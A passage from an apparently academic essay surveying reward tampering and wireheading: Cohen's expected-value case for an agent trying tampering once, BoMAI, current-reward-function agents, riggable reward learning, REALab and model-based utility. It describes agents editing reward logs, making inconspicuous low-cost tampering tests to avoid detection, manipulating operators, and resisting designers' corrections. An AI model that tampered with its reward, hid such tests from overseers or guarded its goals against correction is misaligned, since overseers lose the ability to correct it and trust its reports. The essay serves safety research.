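An agent that is 99.8% sure its reward depends on honest work should therefore still try tampering once. As with the delusion box, the threshold is low because the agent can stop after one failed attempt. It would lose only 0.6 if its guess were wrong and gain 400 if it were right.

For $N$ remaining steps and an honest reward of $h$ per step, the threshold is

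$$p>\frac{h}{N(1-h)+h}$$

The threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the horizon. With a million steps left, the test is worthwhile if the probability is at least about 1.5 in a million.

### How strong a prior would prevent the test

The third assumption matters in the example because an agent that starts out sure enough of the distal reading won't run the test. AIXI weights hypotheses by length, so each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability. If the two readings are the only candidates and the proximal one is nine bits longer, its probability is about 0.0019, and an agent with 1,000 steps left should test it. If it is ten bits longer, its probability is just under 0.001, and the agent should keep working. A difference of 20 bits is enough to prevent the test when a million steps are left, and 30 bits when a billion are left.

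Thirty bits is about four characters of text, so on these numbers designers would not need an enormous bias towards the distal reading to deter even an agent with a very long horizon. But a small change in how the agent represents its world could also change whether it is deterred.

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen replied to the objection that the intended reading might be more natural. Even if the agent finds that reading quite a bit more plausible, Cohen argued, a test that takes little effort and a long horizon would still make tampering worth trying "just in case". Cohen makes an exception for tasks like chess, where the agent can explain all its rewards with the rules of the game. The proximal reading would also require a planet, a computer that simulates the game, and some way to interfere with that computer by moving pawns. Cohen expects the agent to find this so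 unlikely that it never investigates it.

An agent that works with cameras, files and networks already has them in its world model, so the proximal reading adds little complexity. For the coding agent, it might even be the shorter hypothesis, because an agent that knows the file system can easily specify "the number in this file", whereas "what a rater would think of this code" requires a model of the rater.

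The designers could try to teach the agent the distal reading. One of the interviewers suggested holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen pointed out that the message would have to reach the agent through some physical signal, such as a button that people press when a reward is false. The agent could then adopt a new proximal reading, on which its reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. This reading fits the training data as well as the distal one does, though it is slightly more complex. Cohen thought that enough such exceptions might make the proximal reading too complex for the agent to consider, and wanted researchers to study the idea.

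Replacing rewards with demonstrations doesn't remove the ambiguity either. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches what people do, infers what they were trying to achieve, and pursues that. It might conclude that people were trying to bring about good results. But their actions also reliably entered human-like behaviour into the agent's machine, and the agent could take that to be the goal. Cohen thinks an agent is somewhat more likely to dismiss this reading than the proximal reading of a reward.

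### When testing is expensive

In the worked example, the agent loses one step's reward if the test fails. The expected loss is much larger if people might notice. Suppose the test has a 1% chance of leading them to switch the agent off permanently, and that tampering carries no further risk once the test has succeeded. The threshold then rises from 0.15% to about 1.7%. With a 10% chance of shutdown, it is about 17%. Close supervision could therefore make the test not worth running for an agent that cannot yet protect itself.

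But a test can be inconspicuous. If the coding agent can predict closely enough the score it would get without tampering, it learns as much from changing a log entry from 0.80 to 0.81 as from changing it to 1. It can keep writing good code meanwhile, so it loses almost no reward by testing unless someone checks the log. Cohen expects that a brilliant agent would usually find an experiment that sacrifices little reward.

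A short horizon is a more reliable obstacle to experimenting, because the agent has less time to benefit from what it learns. The threshold in the example is about 23% with five steps left and 60% with one step left. An agent that cares only about the next few rewards may have no reason to experiment.

Designers still have to enforce the horizon. Cohen gives the example of an agent that maximises its reward over the next hour, with a clock that signals when the hour ends. If the agent could break the clock within an hour and a half, it might prevent the signal from arriving. The agent might take "the next hour" to mean an hour of real time or the period before the signal, just as it might take its reward to be the number on the box or the number in the camera.

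### Whether the agent plans like this at all

An agent can be designed to violate the second assumption. Cohen has worked on a pessimistic agent that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and judges each plan by the worst of them. In the example, the worst case for the test is 599.4 and the worst case for honest work is 600. The pessimistic agent would therefore keep working as long as the distal reading stayed in its set, however likely it thought the proximal reading was. When all its options look bad, it asks a human mentor to act for it, and over time it learns that the mentor's actions are safe. Cohen thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning won't produce such an agent by accident.

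A more basic objection is that training may not produce an agent that tries to maximise reward. The interviewers raised the AI researcher Alex Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target", which argues that reward selects among possible agents without becoming what they want. Cohen replied that the disagreement is partly about words. Cohen uses "reward" for whatever the agent is trying to maximise, so "the agent believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "the agent wants to win at chess" mean the same thing.

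Cohen's more substantial reply is that an agent that has to learn new tasks as it goes must treat some observations as evidence about its goal. A personal assistant, for example, might treat hearing "perfect, that's great" as evidence. It hears those words through a microphone, and even without any concept of reward, it could interfere with what the microphone picks up.

This reply shows that such an agent has a channel to tamper with, but not that it will consider more than one reading of its goal. An agent trained on a video game where the star it has to collect is always at the right-hand edge of the screen may simply learn to go right, and keep doing so when the star moves. Cohen accepts that this happens but expects such closed-mindedness to limit how capable an agent can become. That is plausible for agents that see their reward while they work. The real coding agent usually doesn't,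 so if it edited the log as an experiment, it would not see the result. The edit could still change its weights, but the agent would not have learned anything by reasoning about the edit.

The interviewers also compared training with evolution, which selected people for having descendants without making most of them care about that most. Cohen answered that evolution is slow, learns only from what actually happens, and has had little time to adapt people to a world with sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could test an agent in imagined situations, and so correct any goal that only happened to coincide with reward in the past. Designers could presumably use the same method to correct an agent that tampers, if they score the imagined cases by what they want rather than by the number in the log.

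### A sealed room and a charge for memory

In an earlier proposal, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) tried to control which reading an agent learns. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes an idealised agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the only door ends the episode, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for any remaining steps.

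BoMAI maximizes only its reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room, and by then the operator has already typed all the episode's rewards. A plan to gain power outside the room would therefore not increase BoMAI's reward.

That reasoning works if BoMAI's reward is the number the operator types. But the computer also stores that number in memory. If BoMAI's reward is the stored number, the agent could increase its reward by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the memory cell. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, BoMAI's history is consistent with both interpretations.

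Cohen and colleagues deal with this by changing the agent's prior. BoMAI's hypotheses are programs that predict its observations and rewards. While an episode is running, each program can use only a fixed number of memory cells, $\ell$. Between episodes, its memory is unlimited. The program's prior weight is proportional to

$$\beta^{\ell},\qquad 0<\beta<1$$

so each additional cell multiplies the weight by $\beta$.

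If reward is what the operator types, a program only has to track the room during an episode. It can compute what happened outside afterward, with unlimited memory. If reward depends on what the operator will do outside, the program has to compute that before it can output the reward, using memory cells that reduce its weight. If this takes ten more cells, the program's weight falls by a factor of about a thousand with $\beta=0.5$ and ten billion with $\beta=0.1$.

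At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the most probable program and plans with it. Cohen and colleagues call a program benign if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that does not depend on what the episode's actions cause outside the room. They prove that the probability of BoMAI using only benign programs from some episode onwards approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses BoMAI's actions in exploratory episodes. These episodes become rarer over time.

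The safety proof makes several assumptions. The room must not leak information, and nobody may tamper with the computer. One of BoMAI's hypotheses must describe the true environment, which in practice means simulating the whole world, so no computer could run BoMAI. Finally, any sufficiently accurate program that is not benign must need more memory during an episode than the true one. As evidence for this last assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at agents that scored above the median on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, and found that the agents' memory use increased with the size of the environment. This supports the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but that is a much weaker claim than the exact comparison the proof needs.

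The guarantee also applies only after enough episodes, and the proof does not say how many. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still offers only informal arguments about the episodes before that. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A smaller $\beta$ strengthens the eventual guarantee but presumably also makes BoMAI keep crude, memory-saving models of the room for longer.

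Even if all of this works, BoMAI does not learn to take its reward to be the quality of its answers. A benign program can take reward to be the number that the operator types, and BoMAI can raise that number by being convincing. Cohen and colleagues accept this because people can survive a misleading answer and learn from it. In the next episode, a team of operators could ask BoMAI for the best argument against its previous proposal. Cohen and colleagues also consider whether BoMAI might demand high rewards by threatening to cause damage outside the room, and reply that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

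Some questions would remain unsuitable for BoMAI no matter how often the operators tried. If an operator with chest pains asked whether to go to hospital, BoMAI would have a reason to answer "no", because a "yes" would make the operator leave the room, ending BoMAI's rewards.

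## Can an agent be built to value something other than the signal?

BoMAI's goal is still a number that it receives. Other researchers have tried to change the goal itself. An ordinary reward maximiser predicts the reward it will receive if it follows a plan. Their alternative agent predicts what the world will be like if it follows the plan, and scores that prediction with its current reward function.

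The two agents differ when a plan would interfere with the reward function. Suppose a warehouse robot gets one point per stacked crate and can reach the computer that counts the points. One plan is to stack 20 crates. Another is to replace the counting program with one that always returns 1,000. A robot that predicts its future reward scores the second plan at 1,000, while a robot that applies its current reward function to the predicted warehouse scores it at 0, because no crates would be stacked there.

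Demski and Garrabrant contrast this with attempts to guard the reward. Designers could build the reward button into the agent as a black box, make the box intelligent, and have it punish the agent for trying to modify the box. An agent that understood the situation would still have a reason to take control of the box. But if the agent uses the box to evaluate the expected outcomes of its plans, the box also evaluates any plan to hack it, and scores that plan badly.

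### Judging whole histories

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that such agents will often work against people. Dewey's alternative, the observation-utility maximiser, scores its whole history of actions and observations with a utility function of its own. If the designers cannot write that function, they can build a value learner, which starts with many candidate functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about them. It chooses its action by

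$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here $h$ is a complete history that might follow the action, and $P(U\mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given that history. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that delivers a sandwich. The drone should go to your workplace if you are at work and to your home if you are at home, so it learns which utility function is right by finding out where you are.

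Scoring histories protects the function, but the agent can still manipulate the function's inputs. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also scored its history with a fixed function, and it used the delusion box to feed itself observations the function scored highly. Because a history includes actions, designers could give a low score to any history in which the agent programs the box, but they would also have to recognise every other action that has the same effect.

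Another weakness of the value learner is that its own actions are part of the history that determines $P(U\mid h)$. Suppose a delivery drone scores higher when it delivers to your home, because the route is easier. If it could send you a false message about a burst pipe, it would gain by luring you home, and would then correctly learn that you were there.

### Utility computed on a model of the world

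*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) dealt with the inputs, starting from an everyday case. Hibbard's dogs were out of sight and silent, so Hibbard believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. That judgement came from a mental model of the house. Someone who cares about the dogs in this way has a reason to avoid delusions, because they would make the model wrong. Films do no harm, because a viewer who knows they are make-believe does not use them to update beliefs about the dogs.

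Hibbard's agent computes its utility in two steps. It first finds the most probable model $q$ of its environment, given its history $h$:

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

The prior $\rho(q)$ favours short models. The agent then computes utility from the states inside that model, including states it cannot observe:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Each $z$ is one way the hidden states might have unfolded. The agent's history now matters only as evidence about $z$ and as a record of what the agent did. If the agent has learned that it can overwrite its own observations, its model includes that fact, and it learns nothing about the world from overwritten observations.

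Hibbard tested the idea on two tiny environments. In one of them, the agent can observe a bit that the environment redraws at random every four steps. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts the bit, and it can use a "delusion box" to replace its view of the bit with any value it chooses. An agent that keeps observing the real bit is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it leaves the false view in place, it can only guess and its average falls to 0.5, so it has no reason to use the delusion box.

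In both of Hibbard's environments, the agent benefits from knowing something, so their design puts a blind agent at a disadvantage. Hibbard noted that in a fully predictable world, an agent with a finished model would place no extra value on further observation. But such an agent would also gain nothing from the box. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* includes a more general argument that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the state behind its observations. A warehouse robot with such a utility function would leave the box alone because false images would not add crates to the shelf, and because it would have trouble stacking crates it couldn't see.

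Hibbard proved that an agent would not rewrite its utility function to make itself value the delusion box, provided that it modifies itself only for a strict improvement and that the environment cannot read or write its program. The proof again relies on the agent judging the modification by its current utility function. A later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), compares this to declining methamphetamine. Hibbard predicts that addiction would end a concern for health and family, and rejects the drug because of that present concern.

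### Pointing at what people want

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski calls an agent's incentive to hack the source of its rewards the "easy problem of wireheading", and says that observation-utility agents solve it. The harder problem is deciding what to put in the utility function. Nobody can write down everything that people want, so designers are likely to refer to it indirectly, with something like "whatever this person values".

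An indirect reference gives the agent something new to manipulate. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An agent whose utility function refers to people's preferences could have a reason to give them this drug, because their new preferences would be easier to satisfy. The agent would be referring to the right thing, people's preferences, and would not have tampered with its own hardware. They conclude that "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." On this view, designers need a stable pointer, which refers to people's values without giving the agent a reason to change them.

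Part of the difficulty is deciding whether the agent should aim at what the person wants now or what they will want later. Only the second aim makes the drug attractive. But a person who has changed their mind for good reasons would want the agent to notice.

### How to read an influence diagram

Dewey and Hibbard argued for particular designs. Everitt and colleagues later worked out which motives each design removes and what assumptions it requires. They used causal influence diagrams, which chart a decision problem with three kinds of node. Squares are choices the agent makes, diamonds are quantities it tries to maximise, and circles are everything else. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that choice.

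Suppose the agent acts at step 1, which changes the state of the world at step 2, which determines the reward. The diagram then contains the path

$$A_1\rightarrow S_2\rightarrow R_2$$

An agent can have a motive to influence something only if the diagram has a path of arrows that runs from one of the agent's choices, through that thing, to one of its rewards. If every path from the thing to the rewards runs through the agent's own later choices, the agent's only possible motive for influencing it is to make it more informative. This is true of a thermometer that the agent reads but that no reward depends on directly. Since an arrow shows only that an effect is possible, a diagram can rule out a motive but cannot establish that the agent has one.

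Everitt and colleagues apply this to their grid of rocks and diamonds, where two floor tiles store the rewards, one for each kind of object. The fuller version also contains a user. The designers want diamonds, but the tiles start with the wrong values, +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects both values. The agent can also walk around the user, or step on the tiles and flip the values itself.

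Let $\Theta_t$ stand for the reward function in force at step $t$, which here means the values on the two tiles. The diagram for an ordinary reward maximiser contains the path above, on which the agent earns reward by moving objects. It also contains

$$A_1\rightarrow\Theta_2\rightarrow R_2$$

on which the agent earns reward by changing the tiles.

### Planning with the present function

The remedy is a small change to the sum that the agent maximises. At step $k$, an ordinary agent adds up the rewards that the function in force at each later step will give. A current-reward-function agent uses today's function for all of them:

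$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The agent might do better if $\Theta_k$ were different, but $\Theta_k$ is set before the agent chooses, so no choice can change it. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

This agent may act inconsistently over time. It could spend ten steps pushing rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then spend the next ten pushing the rocks out to make room for diamonds. The two ways to handle this inconsistency lead to opposite behaviour.

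A "TI-considering" agent (for time-inconsistency) takes the coming change into account. It foresees that after a correction it will choose its actions by the new function, and it judges the results by the old one. Its diagram contains the path

$$A_1\rightarrow\Theta_2\rightarrow A_2\rightarrow S_3\rightarrow R_3$$

The agent does not care about the value of $\Theta_2$ for its own sake, but $\Theta_2$ determines what it will do next, so it has an incentive to keep the function unchanged. On the grid, it leaves the tiles alone, walks around the user and collects rocks.

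A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its current reward function would guide all its later choices, even if that is false. This removes the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$, and with it the only path from the reward function to the rewards the agent is counting. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid the user or to seek the user out. It sets off to collect rocks, passes over the user, and then collects diamonds. If the user had stood in a far corner, the agent would presumably have kept collecting rocks.

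Suppose the grid holds one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. The agents then end up as follows:

| Design | In the goal area | Reward by the function then in force | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Diamond and both rocks | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering agent | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring agent | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

Anyone who looked only at the rewards would rank the best design last.

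Everitt, Kumar and Hutter found the same reversal in an experiment in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. They used a grid in which movable words stated the rule for earning reward, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The rule at first correctly rewarded diamonds, but the grid had more rocks. A standard learner soon found that it could push the reward word so that rocks counted, and then collected rocks. The current-reward-function agent learned separately how to gather rocks and how to gather diamonds, and pursued whichever the rule named at the time. It earned less reward than the standard learner but was much better at collecting diamonds.

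This design needs a reward function that the agent can query to find out what reward an imagined situation would get. The coding agent's company could give it access to the reward model, but could not have a rater score millions of imagined solutions. That access would also make it easy for the agent to search for comments that fool the reward model. Everitt and colleagues state that their designs address tampering but not the problem of specifying a good reward function.

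The designs also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if other people can read the function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. For the TI-considering agent, the function must also carry no information about how the world will behave. Otherwise the agent might alter its function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

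Which variant is better depends on what the designers fear more. A TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidents, such as stepping on a tile by mistake, but also from its designers. A TI-ignoring agent lets the designers correct it but does nothing to protect the function from anyone else. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that some common learning algorithms may already differ in this way. Q-learning, which values an action by assuming the best possible choices afterwards, may be TI-ignoring, while variants of SARSA, which values an action by what the agent actually does next, may be TI-considering.

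### When the agent is still learning what to want

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but never plans for them. If it expects the user to switch the reward from rocks to diamonds tomorrow, it will still bury the diamonds today if they are in its way. An agent that treats its reward function as something to learn can prepare for corrections, but it may also try to influence them. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes its own update to keep its reward at the maximum.

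*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studied when an agent would steer the process that gives it its values. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defined the problem formally. In its main example, a child must become a banker or a doctor, and the first parent the child asks decides which. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 under the banking reward function, and becoming a doctor earns 1 under the medical one.

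They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the right reward function $R$ is a fact about the environment $\mu$, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The child's process meets this definition if the parents always agree. The answer is then already a fact about the world, and the child can learn it from either parent.

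Now suppose the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose which career to want by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a process riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the average of the reward functions it might end up with, as it does here.

In an intermediate case, each parent independently says "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability. The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still determines the answer. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested a comparison with medical trials. The agent's choice has no average effect on an unriggable process, and no effect in any individual case on an uninfluenceable one.

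An agent can still seriously manipulate the process even when its average effect is zero. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black in chess, and its reward function rewards a win for that colour. Before the flip, the agent may choose to swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will choose the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

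Armstrong and colleagues then trained simple learners on a small grid, with money to the north of the starting square, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each turn cost 0.1. They compared a standard agent, which adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, with one that takes the mother's answer as correct whether or not it has heard it. Three of their settings went as follows:

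- The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". The second agent goes straight to the money and earns 9.9. The standard agent walks to the mother first and earns 9.5. It knows what she will say, but the banking reward counts in full only once she has said it.
- Both parents say "doctor". The standard agent avoids them. As long as it has not asked, it gives each career equal weight, so it takes the money and credits itself with 4.9. By the doctor's reward function it has earned −0.1, while the other agent earns 0.9.
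- All four combinations of answers are equally likely. The standard agent asks the father, who is closer, and expects 5.2. If the mother's answer is the correct one, it really earns 2.45 on average, against 5.0 for the agent that asks her.

The detour in the first setting makes the agent worse off by both reward functions, since walking carries the same penalty whichever career is right. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts a loss that is certain under every reward function it might learn, but any riggable process can lead to such a loss if its reward functions are suitably relabeled.

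Their remedy is to make the reward function depend on something the agent can no longer affect. Suppose the agent is told to maximise whatever reward function is written down and put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that function itself. If the instruction instead refers to what people would have written in an hour had they never switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing its own note and has to work out what they would have written.

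Everitt and colleagues use their diagrams to represent this counterfactual design and a more direct one, in which the agent treats the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed, hidden, intended function. On their grid, both agents collect the diamond. The direct learner goes to the user as soon as it can if it knows that the user is trustworthy. The counterfactual agent imagines a harmless policy of walking to the user and staying there, predicts that the tiles would then reward diamonds, and acts on that prediction.

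Both designs leave the agent with a motive to gather information, and nothing in the diagrams prevents it from using coercion to do so. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. The direct learner also needs a rule for how the user's behaviour depends on the intended function. The designers must supply this rule, because the agent never observes the intended function and so can't learn the rule from data. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a real correction as noise. The counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that users would not have made under the harmless policy, even if its own behaviour made the correction necessary.

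Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the process will almost certainly be riggable. This is a heavy restriction because developers routinely correct their systems. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but is TI-ignoring about changes to the process itself. Users could then replace the process if it caused problems, and the agent would have no motive to stop them.

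### Feedback through blocks that an agent can push

Most of these results concern diagrams and small grids. In 2020 Ramana Kumar, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind built REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world for testing whether learning agents tamper with their feedback. Ordinary simulations send the reward to the learning algorithm by a route the agent cannot touch, but REALab sends it through registers made of blocks in the same space as the agent. The learning algorithm reads the feedback from the blocks' positions, so an agent that bumps into a block changes its own feedback. The agent's task was to collect apples.

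In a companion paper, Uesato and colleagues tested a remedy called decoupled approval. It replaces reward with approval, a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is, given its likely consequences. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, performs one and asks the supervisor to judge the other.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to reach for an apple, which deserves an approval of 1, or to push a block, which deserves 0 but adds 5 to whatever the register shows. If the supervisor judges the action the agent performs, reaching scores 1 and pushing scores 5, so training favours pushing. With decoupling, the agent pushes a block half the time, whichever action it asks about, which adds an average of 2.5 to both scores. Reaching averages 3.5 and pushing averages 2.5, so training favours reaching.

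Demski and Garrabrant describe the principle behind earlier work of this kind. In standard reinforcement learning, the feedback about a situation comes from that same situation, so a corrupt situation can produce feedback that wrongly rates it as good. When the feedback comes from elsewhere, an agent can learn correct values even if some of the feedback is corrupt.

In REALab, standard learners learned to disturb the registers at the expense of collecting apples, while agents trained with decoupled approval learned to collect apples. Decoupled approval works only if the distortion in the feedback does not depend on which action the agent asks about, so it would fail if an agent could forge the answers to particular questions. The supervisor must also be able to foresee the consequences of an action that nobody has performed, which is easier when the task is collecting apples than when it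 is changing a large program.

Everitt and colleagues named experiments in such settings as the next step for their designs. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to the idea of training on approval. They proposed MONA, which trains an agent to choose each step for an overseer's immediate approval rather than for later rewards. In their tests, ordinary training produced agents that exploited their reward over several steps, including one that blocked a camera in a grid, and MONA prevented this. Most recent experiments on tampering involve language models, which can edit reward code directly.

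### Rewards computed on beliefs

The remaining problem is that an agent can leave its reward function alone and falsify the function's input. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can place pictures of diamonds over its view. Planning with the current reward function does not help here, because that function counts the diamonds in the pictures.

One solution is to base the reward on the agent's whole history. If some fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, a reward function can reward only that sequence. On the grid, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, walks to the right and then stops. But designers who can write that function already know which actions complete the task, and could program the agent to take them.

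The more useful solution is Hibbard's, which Everitt and colleagues restate. An agent that plans needs a predictive model, which summarises the past in a belief state and uses it to predict future observations. The designers apply the reward function to this belief state instead of the latest image. On the grid, the agent can clear its view, because trying to add a fifth picture removes them all. Its model must therefore track where the real diamonds are to predict what the agent would see after clearing it. Covering the view changes the image but not the belief about where the diamonds are, so the agent gains nothing by doing it.

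The reward function then has to interpret the agent's beliefs, which is hard because retraining can change how the model represents them. Suppose a model represents "90% likely that the diamond is in the goal area" as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and the reward increases with the first number. After retraining, the model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The reward function would now reward the agent for keeping the diamond out, even though neither the world nor the agent's belief about it has changed.

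A TI-considering agent, which takes such changes into account, may have a motive to preserve its predictive model, so it could resist training that would make its beliefs more accurate. It could also accept the new model and alter its reward function to match, if it knew how. A TI-ignoring agent has no motive to interfere with its model, but somebody else has to keep the reward function matched to the model. Otherwise, the agent may come to pursue belief states to which the function assigns the wrong reward.

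Hibbard's agent faces the same difficulty from the start, because its designers must write the utility function before the agent has a model. They can only provide a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", with photographs and other descriptions to help the agent find John Smith in whatever model it learns. The specification might match nothing in the model, or several things at once, and the match might change as the agent learns more. Hibbard thought that designers of agents for the physical world could make specifications flexible enough to handle these cases. Some object that the approach needs an accurate model. Hibbard replied that an agent with a bad model, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, has simpler problems than wireheading.

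That reply covers models that are wrong, but a better model can cause trouble too. Reward was attractive as a target because the number in an agent's input stays the same whatever the agent believes about the world. Hibbard's agent escapes the delusion box by giving up that stability, since its goal refers to things in its world model. If the warehouse robot learns a more accurate physics that describes the building only in terms of fields, its utility function has no crates to count until someone works out which patterns in the fields are crates.

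## Does reward keep its meaning when the agent's picture of the world changes?

De Blanc's 2011 method can translate a goal like the warehouse robot's if the world models are small enough to write out in full.

### Translating a goal into a new model

Each of de Blanc's models has a finite list of hidden states. For each action $x$ the agent can take, a table $T^x$ gives the probabilities of the next state based on the current one. Another table, $A$, gives the probabilities of what the agent observes in that next state.

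The agent has a utility function $U$ over the states of its old model, but now believes a new model. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones, so that a new state $s$ gets the utility $U(\phi(s))$. The map can be probabilistic. If a new state corresponds half to one old state and half to another, it gets the average of their utilities.

To choose the map, de Blanc adds a companion, $\phi^{-1}$, which goes from old states to new ones and need not be an exact inverse. With both maps, each model can simulate the other. The agent can translate its state into the old model, apply the old transition probabilities and translate the result back, and this should give roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same observations. The best pair of maps makes the total mismatch as small as possible:

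$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program searched from ten random starting points, and its best map matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one and split the new middle cell almost equally between the two old middle cells. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other cell got 0, as most people would expect.

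This case was easy because the right end looks different from every other cell, so matching the observations is enough to settle where it goes. If the agent had instead wanted to stand one step from the right end, the same map would give the fourth cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The second value comes from de Blanc's choice of method, and the agent could not learn from any observation whether it ought to be half satisfied there.

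De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is too slow for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, considers the goal of making diamond, which looks much more objective because diamond can be defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. An accurate quantum model should contain something that corresponds to atoms, but Soares expects the correspondence to be convoluted and full of edge cases, and regards the problem as open.

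### The case for immunity

An agent that maximises the reward in its input seems to need none of this. Let $u(h)$ be the utility of a history $h$ of actions and inputs. A world model $M$ affects the value of a plan $a$ only through the probabilities it gives to histories:

$$V_M(a)=\sum_h M(h\mid a)\,u(h)$$

If the agent replaces $M$ with a better model, the probabilities change but $u$ does not, so every history keeps its value. However, Ring and Orseau showed that an agent with such a goal would use a delusion box, which lets it alter its own observations.

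A utility function can have a value for every history and still change what it refers to when the agent's model of the world changes. Hibbard points out that a utility function computed on a learned model can also be a computable function of the observation history, because the history determines the model and the model determines the utility. AIXI has the advantage that its reward is part of its latest input, so the agent can read it off without a model of the world.

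Even AIXI uses some hypotheses that don't specify a reward at every step. These hypotheses are programs that eventually stop producing output, and AIXI can't exclude them because no general procedure can identify them all. For example, a program might predict the agent's inputs up to step 50 and then nothing, leaving the reward at step 51 undefined.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death led to a state where the reward is 0 forever. The zero is a side effect of the formula, which adds up only the rewards that arrive.

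Where zero falls on the reward scale can decide what the agent does. If an agent knows its environment and its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that is certain to end its inputs, as long as some alternative is worth more than zero. If all its rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore make an agent seek out the actions it used to avoid.

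In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They find it just as natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next. One rule they study, the Choquet integral, in effect assumes the worst possible continuation. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 0, ten steps remain, and the agent expects −0.2 per step if it carries on, for a total of −2. If missing rewards count as 0, ending the inputs is better. If the agent assumes the worst, ending them is worth −10, so it carries on. The agent's rewards and beliefs are the same in both cases. Only the convention for valuing missing inputs differs, and the agent can't learn the right convention from the inputs it receives.

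### When the input is part of the world

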